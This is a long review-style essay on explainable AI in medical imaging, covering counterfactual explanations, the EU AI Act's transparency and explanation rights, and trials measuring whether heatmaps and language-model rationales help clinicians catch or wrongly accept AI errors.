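*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* counts an explanation as clinically actionable only if it helps doctors and patients understand when to accept, question or disregard the model's recommendation. Orgad and colleagues' definition doesn't require this, so it is easier to apply. A researcher can observe that a decision changed without settling whether the change was right.

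### What users ask for

In *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues studied the needs of 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. The participants were more interested in practical information that would help them work with the app than in technical details. They planned to use explanations to decide when to trust an identification, get better at recognising birds, take photographs that the app could identify more easily, and give developers feedback. Of the kinds of explanation they saw, they preferred those that referred to parts of the bird, which resembled how people explain an identification.

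The interviews recorded plans and preferences, so they don't show that the explanations would have worked. In HIVE, which Kim also led, people were willing to give up accuracy for explanations that had barely helped them notice errors. The interviews are better evidence of which decisions matter to users. For instance, researchers would not have learned from an overlap score or a test of faithfulness that users might decide to take another photograph.

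Clinicians make similar requests. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about clinical decision support systems. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and respond to an output within their existing routines, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians' needs also varied with their role and the clinical situation, and some learned how a system behaved by experimenting with it. Interviews with sixteen people in one country can't establish how common these views are, and the systems were not limited to images.

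People who want guidance on using a model may also want to know how it works. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes an earlier study by Cai and colleagues, in which pathologists diagnosing prostate cancer wanted to know what data a tool was trained on and how cautious its judgments were. Both facts affect how a pathologist can use the tool. For example, a heatmap of a single slide would not show that a tool tends to call borderline tissue cancerous, but a pathologist who knew this could check its positive results more closely.

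People sometimes favour plausible explanations over useful ones. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven of 14 critical care clinicians wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, and one doctor preferred an explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". Four said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view. An explanation that always matches what a doctor already believes can't correct her when she is wrong. The interviews also suggest that the need for explanation depends on the difficulty of the decision and the clinician's experience. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when the decision was a bed assignment than when it was a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be another lung disease. Another nurse thought junior staff needed explanations most.

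*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about explanations of image diagnoses. They rated a box around the finding combined with a written report best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all types of explanation, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. A high applicability rating is therefore a poor indication of whether an explanation helps physicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

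Physicians also have to consider the legal consequences of being wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about the legal risks of using medical AI and the information they would want from it. The paper notes that physicians already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against negligence claims. A heatmap that makes a physician uneasy might prompt another scan for the same reason. The heatmap would then be actionable, but whether the patient benefits would depend on what the scan shows.

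### The smallest change that alters a decision

The word "actionable" had a narrower meaning before Orgad and colleagues broadened it. In research on recourse, an explanation is actionable if it tells a person what to change to get a different decision. In the standard example, an automated system refuses a bank customer's loan application. *Imaginative Thought* gives the explanation that the customer would have received the loan if she had asked for $2,000 less.

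Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find such explanations by solving an optimization problem. Let x be the customer's data, f the model and t the output she wants. The method searches for altered data x′ that minimize

λ(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes an output that is far from t, and the second penalizes a large change to the data. Increasing λ gives more weight to reaching the desired output. The distance d can divide each change by how much that variable typically varies between people, so that one year and one dollar are not treated as equal changes.

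The smallest change may still be impossible. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among actions a that the person could take:

minimize cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of feasible actions for this person. Suppose a lender computes a score of 2 × income − debt + 0.1 × age, with income and debt in units of €10,000, and approves loans at a score of 9. An applicant aged 30 earns €40,000 and owes €30,000, so her score is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8. Earning €5,000 more, paying off €10,000 or being ten years older would each add the missing point. A(x) excludes age because she cannot choose it. If the cost is the amount of money involved, the best action is to earn €5,000 more. If she cannot increase her income, the best action is to pay off €10,000 of the debt. If she can do neither, no action in A(x) would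 get her the loan, and the lender learns that its model gives her no recourse.

### From loan applications to pixels

Wachter and colleagues' formula works poorly on images because the smallest change is usually invisible. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values. Suppose a cardiomegaly classifier gives it a score of 0.87, which corresponds to 1.90 before the final conversion to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that changing a pixel across its full range would shift the unconverted score by 0.02 on average, and that these effects simply add up. Changing every pixel by 0.002 of its range, in whichever direction lowers the score, would then shift the total by

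50,176 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 2.01

The unconverted score would drop to −0.11 and the final score to 0.47, so the classifier would no longer report an enlarged heart. Each pixel would have changed by about half a shade on a scale of 256 shades of grey. The altered X-ray would look identical to the original, so a radiologist comparing them would learn nothing about hearts or pacemakers. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

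Recourse also assumes that someone can make the change. A loan applicant can ask for a smaller loan, but a patient can't edit her scan. Even if she could, changing the output wouldn't make her heart healthy, whereas changing the lender's decision would get the applicant the loan. If removing the patient's pacemaker changed the classifier's output to "normal", the removal would satisfy the formula even though it could kill her.

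A similar mistake is possible with less drastic actions. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that flags a patient as being at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. This explanation establishes only that the model used blood pressure in its prediction, but a doctor may naturally conclude that sepsis caused the blood pressure to drop and treat the patient accordingly. The doctor may be right, but the explanation doesn't establish that. Likewise, a counterfactual X-ray shows what would change the classifier's output, which doesn't establish what would change the patient's disease.

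Recourse makes more sense for people who control how an image is taken. Merlin's users could move closer to the bird or wait until it turned its head. Someone photographing a mole can improve the light or move hair out of the way. A radiographer can repeat an X-ray if the patient was badly positioned, though this exposes the patient to more radiation. However, none of these people should aim for a particular label. They need to know which change would make the output more likely to be correct, and the formula does not identify that change.

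Counterfactual explanations also suit images of something a person can do differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment in which seven therapists and ten lay people assessed how well stroke survivors moved. The explanations described how an incorrect movement would have to change for the model to classify it as correct. A patient can practise that change, and doing so is also good for her if the model's standard is sound.

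### Swapping regions between photographs

A counterfactual image is still useful to someone who can't carry out the change, because it may reveal what the classifier responded to, as long as the change is visible. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes the changes from a second photograph. When a classifier labels a photograph as one species of bird and a user asks why it is not another, the method takes a photograph of the other species. It then looks for the fewest regions of the first photograph to replace with regions of the second so that the label changes.

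It makes the replacements in the network's feature maps. Let F(I) be the grid of features for the first photograph, with one list of numbers per cell. The mixed grid is

F* = (1 − a) ∘ F(I) + a ∘ P F(I′)

Here a is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the others, P rearranges the cells of the second photograph so that a beak can replace a beak even when the two are in different positions, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The method looks for the a with the fewest ones for which the network assigns F* to the other species. On a 7 × 7 grid, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to replace one cell. A simple search tries them all, keeps the one that most increases the other species' score, and repeats until the label changes. The user then sees the matching regions marked in both photographs.

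Goyal and colleagues tested whether these explanations could teach people to tell two bird species apart. People who saw the swapped regions during training identified about 79% of new birds correctly, compared with about 74% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and about 71% for those who saw no explanations. The differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the experiment is only suggestive. It also measured how well people learned about birds, which is useful but does not show how well they understood the classifier.

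The swapped regions come from real photographs, so the method cannot produce a beak that no bird has. But the result depends on which second photograph the user picks, and the network never receives an image of the mixed bird. Swapping also works best when the classes differ in one part. The width of a heart relative to the chest depends on distant edges, so replacing a few cells may disrupt that relation instead of changing it.

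### Generating an altered image

Later methods create the altered image with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, used a generative adversarial network, which trains the generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Given a chest X-ray, the generator produces a series of copies in which the classifier's score gradually rises or falls. The user can watch the heart widen as the score for cardiomegaly increases.

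Singla and colleagues checked that these changes made medical sense by measuring the ratio of heart width to chest width. They then had radiology residents evaluate different kinds of explanation. Only the counterfactual images significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision compared with no explanation, but the residents rated their own understanding.

More recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) describe one in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. Applied to the X-ray, the procedure would be:

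1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the X-ray, so that its broad layout survives but fine details do not.
2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise.
3. Nudge the result in the direction that lowers the cardiomegaly score and keeps the image close to the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no noise is left.

The classifier may behave erratically on noisy images because it was trained on clean ones. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore compute each nudge from a clean version that the diffusion model produces along the way. If the first step adds very little noise, the heart can hardly change shape, but if it adds a lot, the resulting image may show a different patient.

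The diffusion model is meant to keep the result realistic. It removes noise by making the picture look more like the images it was trained on, so it tends to erase the invisible pattern of an adversarial example and leave changes that a person could see.

### Checking a counterfactual image

Researchers usually ask whether a counterfactual image is valid, close to the original and realistic. It is valid if it changes the classifier's output. Closeness can be measured by the difference in pixels or in another network's features, or by the number of nameable attributes that changed. Researchers often judge realism by comparing the statistics of many generated images with those of real ones. The table applies these tests to four invented alterations of the X-ray that scored 0.87, with 0.5 as the threshold for "enlarged heart".

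| Alteration | New score | Close to the original | Realistic | What a radiologist could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny change in every pixel | 0.47 | Yes | Yes | Nothing, since she can't see it |
| A slightly narrower heart | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | The classifier responds to the heart's size |
| Another patient's normal X-ray | 0.05 | No | Yes | Little, since almost everything differs |
| A grey square over the heart | 0.30 | Partly | No | Little, since the square itself may matter |

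The first alteration passes all three tests but explains nothing, so the tests are necessary but not sufficient. A developer could try to catch such cases by checking whether a second classifier also changes its output. But if only the first classifier relies on pacemakers, an image with the pacemaker removed would fail this check even though it correctly exposes the shortcut.

In medicine, a realistic counterfactual must also be possible in a human body. In *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023) alter measurements taken over time, such as blood pressure, and emphasize that the new values should be physiologically plausible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on language models in medicine, adds that a counterfactual may be of no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification. For a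 developer, though, an implausible change can be the most valuable result. If a classifier changes its diagnosis when the metal token in the corner of an X-ray moves, it has a serious fault, because no disease moves the token.

The generator can also make changes that are unrelated to the classifier. Suppose a generator has learned from X-rays in which pacemakers and wide hearts usually occur together. When it narrows the heart to lower the score, it may also remove the pacemaker, because narrow hearts without pacemakers are more typical of its training data. A developer who sees both changes might conclude that the classifier relies on pacemakers. She can check by making each change separately. For example, the original might score 0.87, the copy with both changes 0.20, a copy with only a narrower heart 0.22, and a copy with only the pacemaker removed 0.86. These scores would show that the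 classifier responds to the heart and that removing the pacemaker was the generator's addition.

The opposite error, in which a generator cannot show a change that would have altered the classifier's output, is harder to notice. Singla and colleagues deliberately trained their generator to preserve devices in the patient's body, so that the altered X-ray would still look like the same patient. A generator that always keeps a pacemaker can never show that a classifier relies on it. The radiologist would see only the heart change and might wrongly conclude that the classifier used nothing else.

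In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) let the user choose which region of an image may change and keep the rest fixed. They argue that when changes are spread over the whole image, people may attribute the new output to whichever change fits their expectations. If altering only the heart changes the output, the developer knows that altering the heart is enough. She doesn't know whether altering only the pacemaker would also be enough until she tests that region, and she can test only the regions she thinks of.

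### Audits with counterfactual images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it (*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, 2023). They generated counterfactual images, which are versions of skin images altered to change each classifier's output, and asked dermatologists to name the medically meaningful differences. The properties that affected the output included some that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of a lesion's pigment.

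The classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and to the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and the lighting, so a clinic could standardize its photographs, and a developer could vary the colours during training. Nobody can change the patient's skin texture, so only the developer can address that dependence. These proposals are fairly concrete in Orgad and colleagues' terms, but validating them would require carrying them out and measuring the errors.

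*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of audit to eight tasks with retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Its generator isolates attributes that affect the classifier and displays each one by strengthening or weakening it in an image. A panel of experts from several fields then interpreted the attributes. Some were known clinical signs, some were physiologically plausible but new, and others apparently reflected circumstances of the data rather than physiology.

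The new attributes partly address the problem of features that people have no word for. A counterfactual image can show an irregularity in the blood vessels before anyone has named it, and a doctor can then look for it in other patients. But an attribute that the panel judges plausible could still be a shortcut, so it would still have to predict disease in new patients.

While these audits involved experts in the field, much of the research on counterfactual explanations has involved no users. *Imaginative Thought* reports more than several hundred algorithms for generating such explanations, but a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of almost 120 papers had tested how people understood the results.

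### Patients and physicians

Counterfactual images fit how physicians already read X-rays. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) reports that CheXplain, a system for explaining chest X-ray analysis, displayed counterfactuals because physicians said they commonly compare normal and abnormal X-rays to reach a decision.

Patients may like counterfactual explanations even more. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This may be because patients want to know what could have turned out differently and what they can still change, while physicians want to know what is wrong. *From Facts to Foils*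 (2025) found that users of automated buildings also valued counterfactual explanations when they wanted control or suggestions, but preferred causal ones when time was short.

Satisfaction is a weak basis for choosing an explanation for patients. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations of wrong answers misled lay people, while physicians' accuracy held steady. A counterfactual explanation could also lead a patient to confuse the model's output with her health, as in the pacemaker example. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling patients in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and making sure they can tell the algorithm's estimate from the doctor's final recommendation.

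### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has three articles relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

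Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. These requirements are close to the guidance on use that clinicians requested in the Dutch interviews. However, Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians had limited legal and organizational support for responding when an output was uncertain or wrong, so a button for overriding the system may not be enough.

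Orgad and colleagues are broadly right that the Act requires explainability for high-risk systems, but neither article requires a heatmap or any other particular explanation for each output. A provider might satisfy much of Article 13 with clear instructions and error rates for different groups of patients. The error rates could be more useful than a heatmap to the radiologist with the pacemaker patient.

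Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk systems. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that neither the AI Act nor the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

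The right also covers only systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients. An X-ray classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under a different annex, so Article 86 would not apply to it.

None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. But it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so patients probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

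## Trials in which professionals decide with explanations

Under the AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system should interpret its output correctly and avoid relying on it too much. Experiments in which professionals make the decisions can test whether a heatmap or a written rationale helps a doctor do either.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

If doctors diagnose better with a model's output and a heatmap than with no aid, the output alone may account for the whole improvement. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs at least three conditions: no aid, the output alone, and the output with the explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between the last two. For example, if radiologists are right about 75% of X-rays without help, 82% with a classifier's diagnosis, and 83% with the diagnosis and a heatmap, the heatmap accounts for only one of the eight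 percentage points gained.

Some of the outputs also have to be wrong. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. An explanation that simply makes the model more convincing will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, and average accuracy can hide this. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, R the doctors' accuracy when the output is right, and W their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

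accuracy = pR + (1 − p)W

Suppose R is 0.90 and W is 0.50 when doctors see only the diagnosis, and 0.95 and 0.35 when they also see the heatmap. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the heatmap raises overall accuracy from 0.82 to 0.83, although doctors do much worse on the cases the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.71. The heatmap lowers overall accuracy whenever the classifier is right less than 75% of the time.

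Researchers also need to know what the doctors would have decided on their own. If a model wrongly suggests pneumonia and a radiologist reports it, she has over-relied on the model only if she would otherwise have reported something else. An experimenter can ask for her diagnosis before revealing the output, have her read the same image with and without the output in separate sessions, or compare her with a control group.

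Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, the reviewers classed 23 as positive, but one of their positive examples is a study in which the explanation itself added almost nothing. The 35 neurosurgeons in that study read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The added gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, and when heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

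### A large gain from step-by-step rationales

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a larger benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

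The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to a control group without advice or to one of three groups with advice from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that also takes images. They did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The groups received different formats:

- **Standard:** one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
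- **Chain of thought:** one diagnosis, with a step-by-step account of the reasons for it.

| Format | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no aid, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

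Only the chain-of-thought group clearly outperformed the 24 radiologists without advice. It also outperformed the standard group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the differential diagnosis group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). The pattern was similar for general radiologists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. Radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, despite the difference in accuracy.

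Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct its errors. They suggest that a list of five diagnoses may seem complete even when it isn't, which discourages physicians from considering others.

### What produced the gain

The chain-of-thought group also received more accurate diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 in the standard format and 13 for the first diagnosis on its list. One more correct diagnosis in 20 would raise the accuracy of someone who always followed GPT-4 by five percentage points. The radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so the extra case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points if they would otherwise have missed it.

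Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for the correctness of each diagnosis and explanation, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the standard format. But chain of thought had no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the standard format and 77.6% without advice. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases on which the advice mattered most. The percentages could also come from as few as eight cases, so a moderate benefit from the rationale remains possible.

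The comparison with the standard format is fragile in other respects. When the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9 that includes zero. The article reports both these figures and 15.1 points for a comparison with no aid, so some of the numbers may be misplaced. Controlling for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers reduced the difference to 2.5 points. That adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because a rationale is longer than a bare diagnosis.

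If rationales helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, radiologists should have followed its wrong advice less often when it included a rationale. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's advice | Standard | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
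| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step rationale as with the standard format. The rationale did far better than the list of five, but mainly because the list was harmful. Its clearest advantage over the standard format came when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was flawed. Checking the reasoning closely should have made radiologists hesitate in those cases, yet they followed the advice in 94.0% of them. These comparisons are rough because the errors fell on different cases in each format, but they are at least as consistent with the rationale persuading radiologists as with it helping them check the advice.

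Outputs in the standard format averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for chain of thought, and some included a brief reason for the diagnosis. The experiment therefore partly compares short explanations with long ones.

The cases also make it hard to apply the result to reading scans. In the article's example, a woman has a tumour that began in her right eye, and the written description already includes a mass in the eye socket, masses in the liver and diseased bone in the spine. GPT-4's rationale repeats these findings and connects them. That may help with the diagnosis, but it does not show that GPT-4 detected anything in the images, whereas a practising radiologist has to find the masses first. The version of GPT-4 dates from early 2024, and a current model would probably make different mistakes and write different rationales. Spitzer and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

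### When the advice is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model, meaning one that errs in a consistent direction for certain patients. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two descriptions came without a model prediction, as a baseline. For the others, 226 participants saw predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

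When clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline, a gain that includes the effect of the predictions themselves. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, which could easily be due to chance, and clinicians were still less accurate than they had been without any model. Odd-looking explanations can expose a model's errors, as Jin and colleagues hope, only if clinicians notice the oddity and act on it. Here, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model's errors.

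A randomized study run in 2022 compared two forms of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses. Its 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of them were residents. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw global explanations, which placed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so neither described a real model.

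| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made physicians more accurate when the advice was right, but the small difference in accuracy when it was wrong was not significant. Physicians rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally useful, although the boxes had changed their decisions.

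The researchers explain the pattern by "simple trust", which they measure as agreement with the advice per second. Its value is high and positive for quick agreement, large and negative for quick disagreement, and near zero for slow decisions. Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it, but the measure cannot distinguish skipped checks from faster ones. A physician can examine a box on an X-ray faster than she can compare two X-rays, so she may agree sooner even if she checks just as carefully.

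It is more worrying that when the advice was wrong, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. But nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. When the advice was right, boxes worked better than example images. The study can't show that either worked better than advice alone, because it had no group that saw the advice without an explanation.

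Heatmaps have not protected doctors from wrong advice either. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without numerical attributes. People had designed these explanations by hand, as in the study of boxes. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at heatmaps no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a third study, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at assessing breast cancer.

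### When doctors reject right advice

Under-reliance on AI can do more harm than over-reliance. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both its prediction and annotations on the scan. Because participants are compared with themselves, differences in ability add much less uncertainty than they do in Spitzer and colleagues' small groups.

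Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. A likely reason is that a small bleed is hard to find but easier to recognise once it is marked, so an annotation gives the reader something she can check.

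The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who diagnoses 80% of scans correctly unaided, this would raise accuracy to 88%. The 1.84 figure is a poor measure of what the annotations contributed, because it compares annotated advice with no AI at all and so includes the benefit of the prediction. The reduction in under-reliance is more relevant. Annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading time, perhaps because readers spent time checking the marks.

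Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance, perhaps partly because the advice was usually right. According to Yesil, it was right for 80% of scans, so participants had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. For example, a participant who rejects 10% of right advice and accepts 30% of wrong advice would still make more errors of under-reliance (four) than of over-reliance (three) over 50 scans. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could easily become the larger problem.

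### Whether expertise protects

Specialists have more knowledge to draw on when judging an explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Columbia DBMI reported that, in the same research, fluent explanations of wrong answers misled lay people.

The physicians and students diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, typing up to three diagnoses for each. A classifier supplied predictions that were right about 79% of the time. Some participants saw only each prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

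Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, while seeing it with GPT-4V's explanation raised accuracy by 17.7. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but in the preprint the 8.1-point difference was not significant. The study doesn't show that the explanation hurt physicians' diagnoses, though it also gives no good evidence that it helped.

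Because wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted it. This inference is weak because the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway and then adopts the model's different wrong diagnosis has over-relied on the model, but her accuracy on that image stays at zero.

The same problem affects how Xu and colleagues identify "deferential" participants, who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Suppose a physician is right about 11.5% of images on her own, ignores the AI completely, and sees two images on which it is wrong. She will miss both with a probability of

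(1 − 0.115)² = 0.78

A participant could count as deferential without ever following the AI. Deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, and medical students were more often deferential than physicians, but both results would arise to some extent even if nobody deferred. A better test would count how often participants switched from their own diagnosis to the model's wrong one.

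Evidence from chest imaging also suggests that expertise helps. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 cases with suggestions and rationales from language models. Readers with more expertise had lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). When the rationales were better, readers had lower odds of rejecting a right suggestion (0.79) but higher odds of accepting a wrong one (1.71).

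In one case, a model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, for a synovial sarcoma, another kind of tumour, and gave a persuasive rationale. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers started with a wrong diagnosis, and all five chose the right one after reading the model's rationale for diagnosing a fungal infection. A persuasive rationale can therefore help or mislead the same group of readers, depending on whether the diagnosis is right.

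Song and colleagues did not randomly assign the quality of the rationales, so other differences between cases may explain part of these associations. Their two setups also differed in both input and accuracy. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases, but it received radiologists' written descriptions instead of the images, so its rationales relied on what radiologists had already seen. GPT-4o received the images and was right in 27% of cases.

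In the 2022 chest X-ray study, physicians' expertise affected when an explanation helped. When the system's advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the system reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence may sway non-specialists, while specialists may distrust example images when the system reports low confidence. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues report in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) that individual clinicians also varied in trust, reliance and performance when they estimated fetal age with explanations based on typical images.

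### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations may make doctors more confident in their diagnoses without making the diagnoses more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues gave dermatologists a system that explains its classification in words and marks the relevant regions of the skin. They were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than when they used an AI that gave no explanation. Xu and colleagues cite this research as finding no significant difference in accuracy. In a later experiment with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues did report better accuracy.

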